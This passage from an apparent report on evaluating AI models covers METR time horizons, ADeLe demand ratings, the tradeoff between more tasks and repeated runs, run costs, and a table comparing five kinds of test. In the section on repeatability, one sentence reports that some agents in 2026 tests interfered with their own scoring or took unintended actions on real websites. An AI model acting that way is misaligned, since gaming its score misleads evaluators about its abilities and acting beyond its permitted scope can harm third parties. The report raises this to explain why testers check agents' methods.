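By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was around 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The measure was thus close to saturation, and models released since then are considerably stronger.

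Even below 16 hours, the estimates for strong models are uncertain. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the set has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. An earlier forecast by the same writer put the horizon at about 24 hours for the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached half that within two months.

The choice of tasks also affects how fast progress appears to be. In early 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons were previously estimated to double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year, while the new version showed recent growth of about tenfold a year. Faster progress accounts for some of the difference, but horizons published before and after the change were measured on different sets of tasks.

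Others suspect that the horizons are too low. People, like models, fail more often as tasks get longer. If a model's success rate falls no faster with length than people's does, people may not pull ahead at any length, and a horizon measured against human performance could grow without limit. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses this idea to reach the absurd figure in its title. It also says that the trend in the slopes is noisy and that projecting the horizon itself makes more sense.

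METR acknowledges limits on what its measure can predict. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar growth in other fields, but the time horizons there had very different absolute lengths. The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The human times come from people who were new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time. A 12-hour horizon is good evidence that a model can finish many well-specified programming tasks of several hours, but much weaker evidence that it can do a day of ordinary work.

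### Predicting success from what a task demands

Length is only one reason why a task is hard. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a 2025 method, uses a language model to rate each question on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. A tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. METR's horizon is similar, but it uses task length in hours instead of demand level.

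Suppose a legal question needs reasoning at level 3 and specialist knowledge at level 4, and a model has an ability of 4.5 in reasoning and 3 in knowledge. We would expect the model to fail for lack of knowledge and a good reference book to help. An overall score of 70% on a law exam would not let us predict either. Bean and colleagues recommend a similar approach for GSM8K, where each problem could have separate ratings for reading comprehension and logical reasoning.

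In tests on 15 language models, ADeLe reportedly predicted performance on individual questions well, including questions from benchmarks that hadn't been used to estimate the models' abilities. Most dynamic tests lack this kind of evidence. However, the questions came from existing benchmarks, so the result is little evidence of how well ADeLe would predict performance on a task with hundreds of steps, where one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. The ratings of what each question demands also depend on the model that assigns them, which may miss a demand it handles easily.

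A 2026 proposal for open-world evaluations would have testers give an agent a long task in a real setting and study what happened in detail, rather than predict success at messy tasks from simpler ones. This removes much of the guesswork about whether the result carries over to real conditions. However, testers can run very few such tasks, and nobody can fully repeat the conditions.

### Few tasks, few runs and high costs

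When tasks are expensive, testers have to choose between running more tasks and repeating the ones they have. GPT-5's results show why new tasks are usually the better choice. Take tasks of which a third always succeed, a third always fail and a third succeed half the time:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, one run each | 12 | 14 points |
| 12 tasks, six runs each | 72 | 12 points |
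| 72 tasks, one run each | 72 | 6 points |

Doing six times as many runs on the same 12 tasks barely reduces the uncertainty in the score, because most of it comes from the choice of tasks. Repeated runs are still necessary to tell whether a model can do one particular task dependably.

Each run can be expensive. Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, according to figures cited in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). At that price, the 72 runs would cost about $1,900, and a set of about 1,000 runs, as in a METR evaluation, would cost about $26,500. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, partly because the software that runs the tasks breaks or the tasks need repair. Real-work tests also require experts to spend time reading every result.

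Later testers may be unable to repeat an interactive test. If a task uses a live website, the owner can redesign the page or block automated visitors, so a model that fails next year may have faced a harder task than a model that succeeded this year. A frozen copy of the website avoids this but makes the task less realistic. During tests in 2026, some agents also interfered with their own scoring or took unintended actions on real websites, so testers have to examine how an agent reached its score and limit what it can access.

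Results from tests of real work are also hard to compare over time because the testers keep changing the tasks. Epoch, for example, removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but a model that improves only on those tasks will appear to have made no progress. With only a dozen tasks, it is hard to put scores from different versions of the test on a common scale.

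### The five kinds of test compared

These ratings are for a typical test of each kind, and a well-designed one can do better. Real-work tests come closest to what most users care about, but they are among the hardest to repeat.

| Kind of test | Resistance to memorization | Reliability | Comparability over time | Cost | Evidence of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static knowledge | Low once public | High with many questions | High until saturation or leaks | Low | Moderate: scores rise with those on other benchmarks, but separate the top models poorly |
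| Generated questions | High for answers, low for familiar methods | High with many templates | Moderate, if testers equate the versions | Low | Little beyond similar questions |
| Interactive | High for private tasks, unless developers train on similar ones | Moderate to low, since tasks are few and the harness matters | Moderate while tasks and harness stay the same | High | Some for software tasks, little for learning in general |
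| Forecasting | Very high in live tests | Low at first, because one event can decide many questions | Low, since difficulty changes each round | Low per question, but slow | Direct for forecasting, little for other abilities |
| Real work | High if the tasks stay private | Low to moderate, with few tasks and human graders | Low when testers replace tasks | High | Strong for the same kind of work, weak for other workplaces |
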